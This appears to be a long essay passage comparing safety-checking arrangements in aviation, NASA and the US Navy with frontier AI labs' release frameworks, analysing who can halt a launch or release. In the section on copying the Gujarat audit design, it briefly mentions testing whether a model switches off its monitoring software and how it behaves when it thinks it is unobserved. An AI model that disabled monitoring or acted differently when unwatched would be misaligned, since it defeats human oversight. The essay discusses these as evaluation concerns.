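Boeing's 737 MAX is a better case for studying pay and careers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new American airliner, but the law lets it delegate much of the checking to employees of the manufacturer. These employees, called authorised representatives when the FAA certified the MAX, examine designs and tests on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays and supervises them.

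Regulators around the world delegate work to manufacturers' engineers because these engineers know their aircraft better than a small public agency can. The FAA's system was not obviously failing, since American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. In principle, the FAA delegates routine work and keeps the new or dangerous parts for itself.

In practice the FAA gave up much more, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91 tasks. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 24 engineers to oversee some 1,500 representatives, or one for every 62.

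An earlier change had also weakened the representatives' ties to the FAA. Until the 2000s, the FAA appointed individual engineers, many of them company employees, and each had a contact at the agency. Under the newer system, Boeing chose and managed the representatives, and their questions generally went through company managers and advisers first. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that under the old one "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" for failing to decide as the FAA would. Manufacturers paid many of these engineers under both systems, but control over ending their appointments changed, so the engineer's account suggests that control over careers matters separately from pay. However, this is one person's recollection, and the FAA rarely removed anyone under either system.

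### What the representatives knew

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected its stability in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS repeatedly on two flights, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019. The crews could not regain control, and the crashes killed 346 people.

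Boeing's representatives had come across several of the problems years earlier.

| When | What a representative knew | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Boeing planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training | The representative agreed |
| 2015 | MCAS might be vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor | The representative raised it, but Boeing delivered the aircraft with MCAS relying on one sensor |
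| 2015–2018 | In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result "catastrophic" | Four representatives knew, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA |
| 2016 | Pilots might struggle if MCAS activated repeatedly | Boeing made minor adjustments and decided that it had not really broken any requirement; nobody told the FAA |
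| 2017 | A warning that the aircraft's two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet | The representative did not tell the FAA, and Boeing kept delivering the aircraft |

The simulator result was especially important because federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.

Boeing disputed the committee's account of the 2013 meeting. Its lawyer wrote that the participants had agreed to keep using the name MCAS. But the same record shows that they meant to use the name inside the company and describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the older system.

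The engineers who asked about the sensor and about repeated activation were closer to being sidelined than captured. They had noticed two of the central dangers, but their colleagues reassured them, and no rule required them to tell the FAA. The representative who agreed to play down MCAS fits the definition of capture better, because that decision served Boeing's wish to avoid extra costs.

Shared assumptions help explain why the reassurance worked. Boeing's engineers treated MCAS as a small addition to a familiar aircraft and expected pilots to correct any fault quickly. On those assumptions, a bad sensor would be a nuisance, not a disaster. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, both Boeing and the FAA had also come to equate compliance with safety. In several cases, the representatives broke no rule by staying silent.

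Better representatives might not have been enough, because the FAA did not share information well internally. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Within hours the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign, although FAA test pilots in another office did.

### Evidence of pressure

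In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its staff who served as FAA representatives, and more than 520 took part. Of the respondents, 39 per cent said they had experienced undue pressure, most of them more than once, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Respondents mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of serving as both the FAA's representative and Boeing's own expert.

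Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, chose to stress that 97 per cent understood how to report pressure. That is compatible with the other results, because people can know the procedure and still be afraid to use it. The survey measured how people felt, so it cannot show how many decisions the pressure changed. If Boeing had about 1,500 representatives at the time, roughly two-thirds did not take part, and their experiences may have been better or worse.

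Regulators can be captured too. The committee described FAA managers siding with Boeing against their own specialists over rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In a survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff that ended in early 2020, 56 per cent of respondents in the aircraft certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions, but 71 per cent of all respondents believed their immediate manager supported safety. Only a quarter of those surveyed replied, so these percentages are a rough guide to staff opinion.

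### Reforms up to 2026

In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires the FAA to approve each of the representatives a company chooses, penalises managers who interfere with them and makes manufacturers disclose safety-critical information. In 2024 an expert panel appointed by the FAA reported that Boeing had changed how it managed its representatives, leaving fewer opportunities for retaliation against them. But the panel thought Boeing could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and layoffs.

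The FAA had also taken back the job of checking individual MAX and 787 aircraft before delivery. In July 2026, it returned this work to Boeing for all new aircraft of both types, according to Scripps News' *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying planes after years of safety* (2026). Walsh (2026) reports in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* that the decision followed an eight-month safety review.

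Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) reports that Boeing regained the power to issue airworthiness certificates before delivery. Such a certificate confirms that a particular aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The change did not restore the old system of design approval. MCAS was a fault in the design itself, so checking each finished aircraft against that design would not have caught it.

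The FAA also certified the 737-10, the largest version of the MAX, in 2026. Boeing (2026) announced that the aircraft has an enhanced system for measuring the angle of attack, which the faulty sensors had misread. Boeing has improved the equipment involved in the crashes, but this is weak evidence about whether its representatives now find it easier to contradict their managers.

### The Gujarat experiment

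The Boeing case cannot show what would have happened if someone else had appointed and paid the representatives, but an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat comes much closer. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported the truth could lose the client.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories over two years. About half kept the old arrangement. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at a random sample of factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were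 accurate.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, when 59 per cent actually did. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest ones.

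Some auditors worked under both systems, and they too reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the old system had made ordinary people dishonest rather than attracted unusually dishonest people. But the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

### What an employer could copy

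An AI lab could adopt parts of this system for its own alignment staff. Someone outside the product team could choose at random which qualified evaluators test each model. The lab could pay the evaluators from a central budget and keep their bonuses and promotions independent of the release date. A second team could repeat a random sample of the tests without telling the original evaluators which ones, and the lab could reward evaluators whose results the second team reproduced.

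A lab could not copy the separation between the auditor and the business. A Gujarati auditor's fee came from neither the factory nor its owner. A lab employee's salary comes from the company, whichever budget it is drawn from, and if they own shares, a delayed release may cost them money however well their manager treats them. Random assignment is also less effective when a lab has only a few important models and all of its evaluators depend on the success of the same company.

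The factories also had reason to change because the regulator received the audits and could punish factories. An internal evaluator usually reports to the company that wants to release the model. Unless the lab shares the evaluator's findings with someone outside, accurate tests may only help its managers understand a risk they have already decided to take.

Repeat tests also work only when there is something definite to measure. Two engineers can sample the same chimney and compare their readings with a legal limit. Two teams can check whether a model switched off its monitoring software in a test, but they could agree on how it will behave when it does not think it is being tested and both be wrong, because they share the same assumption. A second team checking Cherwell's multiplication would also have agreed with him, because he had multiplied correctly.

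## The power to stop a launch

Most of the advisers described so far could only object. If the decision-maker disagreed with them, the bombing raid or the aircraft delivery went ahead. When an adviser has hold power, the decision-maker has to satisfy them before acting. But formal authority doesn't reliably predict who gets their way. During the Second World War, a young physicist with no power to close a uranium plant persuaded the American army to change how it ran the plant. In 1986 NASA needed a contractor's consent to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and the contractor refused at first but consented the same evening.

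### Feynman at Oak Ridge

The American atomic bomb project separated uranium-235, the explosive form of uranium, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, while physicists at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bomb. To keep the work secret, the army let almost no information pass between the two sites. Most people at Oak Ridge did not know what the uranium was for, and even senior staff there did not know exactly how the bomb would work.

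The physicist Richard Feynman recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* that the plant kept getting its measurements of uranium-235 wrong, so his colleague Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see why. Segrè saw workers wheeling a large bottle of uranium solution through the plant and asked whether they would handle the purified uranium the same way, and they said they would.

The army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and that the plant would never hold that much purified material. But it did not know that water slows neutrons, which makes them much better at splitting uranium. Feynman's rough figure was that a chain reaction in water needs less than a hundredth as much uranium as a bomb does. Radiation from such a reaction could kill anyone nearby.

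J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, had two groups calculate how much uranium the Oak Ridge plant could safely keep together. Feynman's group worked on dry powder and the other on solutions. When Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge, he found more danger than Segrè had reported. For example, Segrè had noticed a large stack of boxes in one room but not the stack on the other side of the wall. The plant only had to add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and keep the boxes farther apart.

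The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the staff these rules without explaining neutrons. Feynman replied that nobody could follow such rules without understanding them, and that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were fully informed. Oppenheimer had given him the wording about responsibility before the trip. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. Engineers at Oak Ridge then learned to do the calculations themselves and began redesigning the plant.

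Feynman could not have stopped production. But if the colonel had refused his request, the colonel alone would have been responsible for a danger he could not assess. Granting the request also took little time and meant giving up only some secrecy. And unlike the atomic scientists who later objected to using the bomb, Feynman wanted the same thing as the army.

The story comes mainly from Feynman, who told it long afterwards and for laughs. *Searching for a response* (2019), a paper on his wartime work on amplifiers, also reports that Oppenheimer sent him to Oak Ridge to prevent a nuclear accident, but does not describe the exchange with the colonel.

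### The night before Challenger's launch

The shuttle launched with two solid-fuel boosters, which Morton Thiokol built in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments against the hot gas inside. Since 1982 NASA had classified the seal as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle.

In 1985, a primary O-ring failed to seal a nozzle joint during a shuttle flight, and NASA put a formal constraint on later launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, waived it six times in a row. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) found that the officials above him who ran the shuttle programme did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

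On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C). At 5:45 p.m., Florida time, the company told Marshall that it was worried and thought the launch should wait until at least noon. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, took this as a recommendation to delay, and suggested warning Arnold Aldrich, the manager of the whole shuttle programme. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol had only raised questions that needed looking into, and did not tell Aldrich.

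A second teleconference began at 8:45 p.m. The Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly explained that the joint flexed as the booster ignited, which widened the gap that the rings had to fill. Tests suggested that the secondary ring would stay in contact with the metal for about the first 170 milliseconds but might not after that. Cold rubber is stiff, and Boisjoly compared using it to seal the joint to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. If the primary ring sealed too slowly, the secondary ring might no longer be able to take over.

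His best evidence came from the 53°F flight in January 1985. Gas had blown past the primary rings in two joints and left black grease along an 80-degree arc of one joint and a 110-degree arc of the other. When someone on the line pointed out that a flight at 75°F had leaked too, Boisjoly answered that it had leaked much less. Asked to quantify his concern, he said he could not. He and his colleague Arnold Thompson had been trying since October to get data on how well cold rubber springs back.

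The engineers' case had other gaps. Two flights are too few to establish a trend, and comparing two flights that both leaked does not show how often warm and cold joints leak. A better test would have compared all 24 earlier flights, including those with no damage, but nobody who testified about the call mentioned this. Two tests at 30°F also weakened their case because the rings sealed in time, though in a test device and not a real joint. And 53°F was only the lowest temperature they had experience with, so they had no evidence that the seal would work at 52°F or that it would fail.

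Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, nevertheless recommended not launching below 53°F. Joseph Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, would not recommend a launch either when Mulloy asked him. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy argued that the data did not support the recommendation, and complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. He added that the shuttle might not fly until April under such a rule, although he thought only the people with him in Florida had heard that remark.

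At this point Thiokol had stopped the launch. Kilminster then asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, later testified that NASA had directed the company to reassess its data. Mulloy denied this and said the private discussion was Thiokol's idea.

The discussion lasted about half an hour. Thompson sketched the joint again, and Boisjoly showed photographs of the blackened grease, but both stopped when they saw they were not persuading the managers. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision, and asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Mason, Lund, Kilminster and one other manager then made the decision. They reasoned that the primary ring could survive three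 times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the secondary ring would be in position if the primary failed.

At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing. After the call, McDonald kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz, and told them he would not want to explain this launch to a board of inquiry. Soon afterwards Mulloy and Reinartz called Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings.

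Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, and all seven people on board died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in the right-hand booster. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F recommendation.

### Who had to prove what

Before every earlier flight, Thiokol had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready. Lund told the commission that on this night he and his colleagues found themselves trying, and failing, to prove that the motor would not work. He did not notice the change until days later.

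Feynman, who by now was a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that this proof was impossible. Five of the joints had held, so anyone who had "proved" that the cold would make them all fail would have been wrong. The engineers could only show that there was a risk. Suppose that each of the six joints had an independent one-in-six chance of failing in the cold. Any particular joint would probably hold, but the chance of at least one failing would be:

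1 − (5/6)<sup>6</sup> ≈ 67 per cent

In its final message, Thiokol acknowledged that temperature was a concern and described the data as inconclusive. Inconclusive data would have been a reason to wait under the usual rule, but the reversed rule allowed the launch. An AI lab has to choose between these rules whenever its tests cannot settle whether a new model is dangerous.

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". Boisjoly and Lund both described unusual pressure from NASA that evening, but Mason said that Hardy's and Mulloy's remarks had made little difference to him.

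The sociologist Diane Vaughan looked for the cause in the years before the launch. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) summarises her idea of the "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually redefine an anomaly as normal. She also described "structural secrecy", a lack of communication between the layers of an organisation.

The commission's own evidence supports her on both points. Aldrich found that one flight review in 1984 gave figures for O-ring erosion. By 1985, the reviews recorded only that the erosion had happened again and was not a concern. Mulloy's office did not classify the erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the system that would have brought it to Aldrich's attention.

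The two explanations are compatible. Vaughan's better explains why experienced engineers at Marshall found Thiokol's warning so unconvincing, since they had watched damaged rings come back from successful flights. Pressure better explains why Thiokol's managers changed their answer within half an hour, with only old test results to discuss. The difference matters for the remedy, because a checker who does not depend on the customer can resist pressure but may still sincerely approve the launch after growing used to the same damage.

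### Columbia and the missing photographs

In January 2003, during the launch of another shuttle, Columbia, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. *Decision Making at NASA* (2003), by the board that investigated the accident, explains that NASA's original design rules did not allow the tank to shed foam, because the shuttle's heat protection was so fragile that a thumbnail could mark it. But foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem.

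Columbia was already in orbit, so the engineers had no launch to stop. They wanted photographs of the wing. Bob Page, who led the group studying film of the launch, asked shuttle manager Wayne Hale to look into using secret military equipment. Hale agreed and took up the request on the fifth day of the flight, according to a NASA case study (2011). A team of engineers assessing the damage also asked for images, but the shuttle's managers turned the request down.

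Linda Ham, who led the team managing the mission, said she never learned of the requests. According to The New York Times (2003), she said she had heard that somebody wanted images and spent much of 22 January asking who, without finding out. Rodney Rocha, a senior structural engineer on the damage team, later said he regretted not speaking up at a meeting Ham attended. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) criticises managers for spending at least as much time on whether people had followed procedure as on why anyone would want images.

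Without photographs, the engineers had to estimate the damage using a computer model called Crater. The foam was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. They spent forty minutes briefing the engineers supporting the flight, but Ham's team discussed the briefing for only three minutes. The engineers who had estimated the damage had to prove that the wing was in danger before managers would order the photographs that might have proved it. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

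Managers heard the Challenger engineers' argument and rejected it. The Columbia engineers' worries did not reach the mission managers as a clear request that somebody had to accept or refuse. The Columbia engineers needed the authority to order an inspection. A veto over launches would not have helped them, because the shuttle was already in orbit and would come home unless somebody intervened. It is less certain that photographs would have saved the crew. Managers were convinced that nothing could be done about serious damage, but they had not studied the question.

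### Safety staff on the programme's budget

NASA employed safety staff who could have pressed for the photographs, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found them largely silent. One reason was that the shuttle programme "bought" work from the safety organisation at each space centre, so the programme's budget affected how much checking it received. The safety experts' livelihoods depended on the programme they were supposed to check, much as Boeing paid the engineers who checked the 737 MAX for the regulator. They also lacked the means to do their own detailed analysis, so they had to either approve the programme's studies or argue against people who knew more.

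Their roles overlapped too. One official in Houston advised the shuttle's manager on safety and also ran the review used to tell NASA headquarters whether the safety preparations were good enough, so in effect this official was reviewing their own work.

After Challenger, the Rogers Commission recommended an independent office with direct authority over safety throughout NASA. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, as the board recounts in *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003). In 1990 Congress's auditors found that safety offices at the space centres got most of their money from the activities they oversaw. They suggested central funding, which NASA had still not introduced when it lost Columbia.

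A task force proposed a stronger remedy in 2002. An independent safety group would hold one of three "keys" needed to certify a launch, with NASA and its main contractor holding the others. The board thought the proposal was imperfect, but agreed that an independent group should be able to stop launch preparations or intervene after launch.

It also recommended a separate technical authority, which Spaceflight Now reports would have complete control over the shuttle's technical requirements and any waivers to them. Programme managers could still decide what to build and when to fly, but they could no longer waive a rule that was delaying them. Board member Stephen Turcotte told reporters that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins" (quoted in Warwick). Under this arrangement, Mulloy could not have waived the O-ring constraint himself.

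NASA later separated technical authority from programme management, and the shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew before it retired in 2011. This is weak evidence that the reform worked. The shuttle had suffered two fatal accidents in 113 flights, and even at that rate it had about a two-in-three chance of completing 22 flights safely. NASA also made technical changes to reduce the danger from foam, so any improvement in safety could have come from those changes rather than the new authority.

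### How the US Navy certifies submarines

The board drew partly on the American navy's SUBSAFE programme, which certifies that submarines can keep water out and recover if it gets in. The navy created it after the submarine Thresher sank in April 1963 with 129 people aboard. Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to sea pressure. During its last shipyard stay, inspectors had tested 145 of them, on condition that this did not delay the vessel, and found 14 per cent substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of the joints would have been substandard. Investigators believe that at least one of them gave way.

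The programme divides responsibility among three offices, as Sullivan (2003) explained to Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. A programme manager handles cost and schedule and must ensure that the submarine meets the rules. A technical authority sets those rules and decides on any exceptions. A safety office audits the work. When a new or overhauled submarine is ready, the programme manager presents the evidence to a senior official with the other two present. Any of them can stop the process until the problem is resolved.

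The evidence has to include signed records of the work, such as weld forms and test results. If a record is missing, the navy will not certify the work, however good it is. Because the builder always has to prove that the submarine is safe, an inspector with a doubt doesn't have to prove that it will sink.

Between 1915 and 1963 the navy lost sixteen submarines to non-combat causes, about one every three years. In the next forty years, up to Sullivan's testimony, it lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. NAVSEA, the navy command that runs the programme, later confirmed that no certified submarine had ever been lost.

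If the old rate had continued, the navy would have lost about thirteen submarines in those forty years. Luck cannot explain so large a fall, but SUBSAFE may not explain all of it. The earlier period includes two world wars and the primitive submarines of 1915, and the figures are not adjusted for the number of submarines at sea. Better designs and training would probably have reduced losses anyway. The record is still much better than the shuttle's, and the programme directly addressed the kind of fault that probably sank Thresher.

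The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit, independently checks rockets for the US Air Force and writes a formal letter when one is ready to launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reports that 2.9 per cent of these launches failed, compared with 14.6 per cent of commercial ones. The two groups may have differed in their rockets and budgets as well as in who checked them.

### The costs of a hold

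A checker who can stop an action will sometimes stop one that would have gone well. Mulloy reasonably worried that if Thiokol's limit became a permanent rule, the shuttle might lose many winter launch days based on two flights with leaks.

But accidents cause delays too. The loss of Challenger grounded the shuttle for 32 months. Counting only time, a two-month delay, to the beginning of April, was worthwhile if it avoided a risk of more than about 6 per cent (2 ÷ 32), and a one-day delay if it avoided a risk of more than about 0.1 per cent. This leaves out the seven deaths and the recovery, which a White House committee estimated had cost $12 billion. Waiting one day was therefore easy to justify even if Boisjoly was probably wrong, but the case for waiting until April depended on a much higher estimate of the risk.

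No organisation can stop for every doubt, however. At the time of the Columbia accident, NASA listed 4,222 parts of the shuttle whose failure would destroy it and kill the crew. When NASA could not redesign or replace such a part, it granted a waiver. It had done so for 3,233 of them (77 per cent), and more than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review. Each waiver may have been sensible when NASA granted it, but when three-quarters of the most dangerous parts have one, managers can no longer use waivers to identify which parts to worry about.

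Under SUBSAFE, waivers are exceptions, but success led people to relax its standards too. In the mid-1980s reviewers found that people had begun to treat its requirements as goals, and the loss of Challenger made fixing this more urgent. The navy now makes staff listen every year to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. The checks also need skilled people, and Sullivan told Congress that staff cuts made him doubt whether the navy could keep supplying those people.

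Decision-makers may also hand their own responsibility to the checker. Hardy would not launch without Thiokol's agreement, but once he had it in writing he did not ask why the company had changed its mind. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, learned a few hours before the launch that some people at Thiokol had opposed it. He did not pass this on, partly because he had seen Kilminster's signature on the final recommendation. NASA's managers were thus relying on a recommendation that Thiokol's managers had changed in deference to NASA. SUBSAFE guards against this shift of responsibility by making the programme manager personally attest that the submarine is ready, even though two other offices have checked it.

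## How frontier AI labs decide whether to release a model

At the leading AI labs, alignment staff test a new model, write up what they find and argue about the results, but more senior people decide whether to release it. Alignment staff cannot hold up a release themselves, whereas under SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, a safety office can hold up a submarine that the programme manager wants at sea.

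Each lab sets out the process in its safety framework. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that their shared features include conditions for halting development and some form of internal and external oversight. The labs also use a similar basic method, in which staff test whether a model has crossed a threshold of danger that calls for stronger safeguards. They differ mainly in who has to be convinced that the safeguards are good enough.

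### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect in July 2026 and was still the latest version in mid-November. It centres on Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The company's own specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Other employees look for weaknesses in it, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders to do the same. The draft and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any release that depends on it can go ahead.

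The officer's approval is required, and no other single safety official at the three labs has that power. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A founder can refuse a chief executive more easily than a junior researcher can, but he also has far more at stake in the company's success. The policy does not prevent the company from replacing an officer who refuses, or specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. The specialists who run the tests and draft the report only advise.

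Their criticism does reach people above the chief executive, which Dickins's section at Bomber Command could not count on. After approving a report, the chief executive and the officer must send it, their decision and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in Anthropic and can choose most of its directors. But the board and the trustees normally receive these papers after the decision. Their approval is necessary only when the decision rests in major part on marginal risk analysis, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risks that other companies' models already create.

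Risk Reports also do not coincide with releases. If Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it has to publish a separate analysis. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to do so after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic could therefore use a model for research for weeks before anyone outside the company read about the danger. The next Risk Report has to explain how the company decided to use such a model and whether the decision still looks reasonable, so executives have to account for internal use, but mostly after it has begun.

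### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic used to make a stronger commitment about when it would release a model. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic had to wait until those safeguards were ready, whatever its competitors did.

Anthropic (2026) replaced that version in February, saying it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The new policy introduced the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and public policy. These goals are not binding, but the company publicly grades its own progress on them. It also publishes recommendations for the whole industry, which are stricter than its own plans, and says it cannot commit to following them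 on its own.

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on every lab's models. If a careful lab paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful labs would determine how fast AI develops. The careful lab would also lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy, so its pause could leave everyone less safe.

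Whether a pause by one lab would reduce the total risk depends on how much more dangerous the other labs would become. Suppose a careful lab's models carry a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe and a careless rival's carry 3 per cent, making about 4 per cent together. If the careful lab stops, the total risk goes up if the rival's risk rises to 5 per cent, but goes down if it rises only to 3.5 per cent. Nobody has measured this effect, and Anthropic writes that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

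Critics doubted that a lab should give up a fixed rule for this reason. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told *TIME* that without thresholds that could trigger a halt, the danger might rise gradually and never set off an alarm. Any lab can also make the same argument, because each can believe it is more careful than its rivals. The old promise was useful because it would have applied even when waiting hurt the company. Under the new policy, the company that wants to release a model also estimates what a pause would do to everyone else. Requiring the trustees' approval in such cases guards against self-serving estimates, though the trustees rely largely on the company for information.

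Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that can largely automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. It must then match their precautions before going ahead. Neither promise applies if even one competitor has such a model but cannot make that argument.

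Someone who wants a delay can invoke either promise only with evidence about what other companies are building or how well they protect it. Anthropic expects that it often will not have enough information. Thiokol's engineers faced a similar problem when NASA's managers wanted proof that the booster would fail. Anthropic remains free to pause in any circumstances, but an alignment researcher who favors a pause can no longer simply point to a rule.

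The thresholds have also changed. One of Anthropic's used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people make new biological or chemical weapons. Since May 2026, it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts needed to make them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company concedes in its August Risk Report that its models may give such people significant help, but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold.

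The threshold for automated research is also demanding. A model crosses it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI doubles the pace of progress, so that two years' progress takes one. If computing power and better algorithms normally make AI training nine times as effective each year, doubling the pace would mean making it 81 times (9 × 9) as effective in a year. In July, Anthropic added that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were greatly speeding up the work but other factors were slowing it by as much, because the trend might then simply continue.

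Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July. An adviser who objects that a model has crossed a threshold has a weaker case if the company can change the threshold a few months later. Each revision may still have improved the definition, and not all of them weakened the policy. The April revision, for example, gave the trustees the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

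### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

At OpenAI, the advice comes from the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own leaders. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model with "High" ability in one of these areas makes existing dangers significantly worse and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" ability creates a new kind of danger and needs adequate safeguards during development.

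At OpenAI, staff first run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. An advisory group then decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or needs deeper study, such as testing by human experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also reviews a Safeguards Report on the planned protections and the remaining risk. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. OpenAI asks the group to make its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as possible.

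The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. OpenAI states that its leadership can decide without the group, so the group cannot block a release by refusing to finish its work. The leadership also chooses the group's chair and appoints its members for one-year terms, so members who repeatedly recommended delays would need the leaders they had frustrated to reappoint them.

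The group does have some binding powers. It approves the descriptions of how each kind of harm could happen, and it decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. Above the leadership, the board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions. The board can reverse those decisions, but only if directors learn of a disagreement in time. Employees can request a summary of the group's recommendation, but OpenAI does not promise to publish the recommendations or say when the leadership has overruled them.

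OpenAI has its own version of Anthropic's argument about competitors. It can relax its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, it must announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer.

OpenAI's framework covers important agents used only inside the company, but the required safeguards depend on the type of danger. A model with High ability in cyberattacks needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. For a model with High ability to speed up AI research, the main safeguards table requires only security controls, such as protection against theft. OpenAI also requires a report on misalignment if a High model can carry out a dangerous plan over a long period without human direction.

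The online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the framework's attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI does not specify how certain it must be that safeguards work. This omission matters because the chief executive decides when there is doubt about the safeguards.

OpenAI began changing this system in August 2026. It paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), it was also preparing another version of the framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement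 learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Such a rule would require the people running the training to make the case for its safety, as SUBSAFE requires of shipbuilders. OpenAI was still working on a framework to put this into practice.

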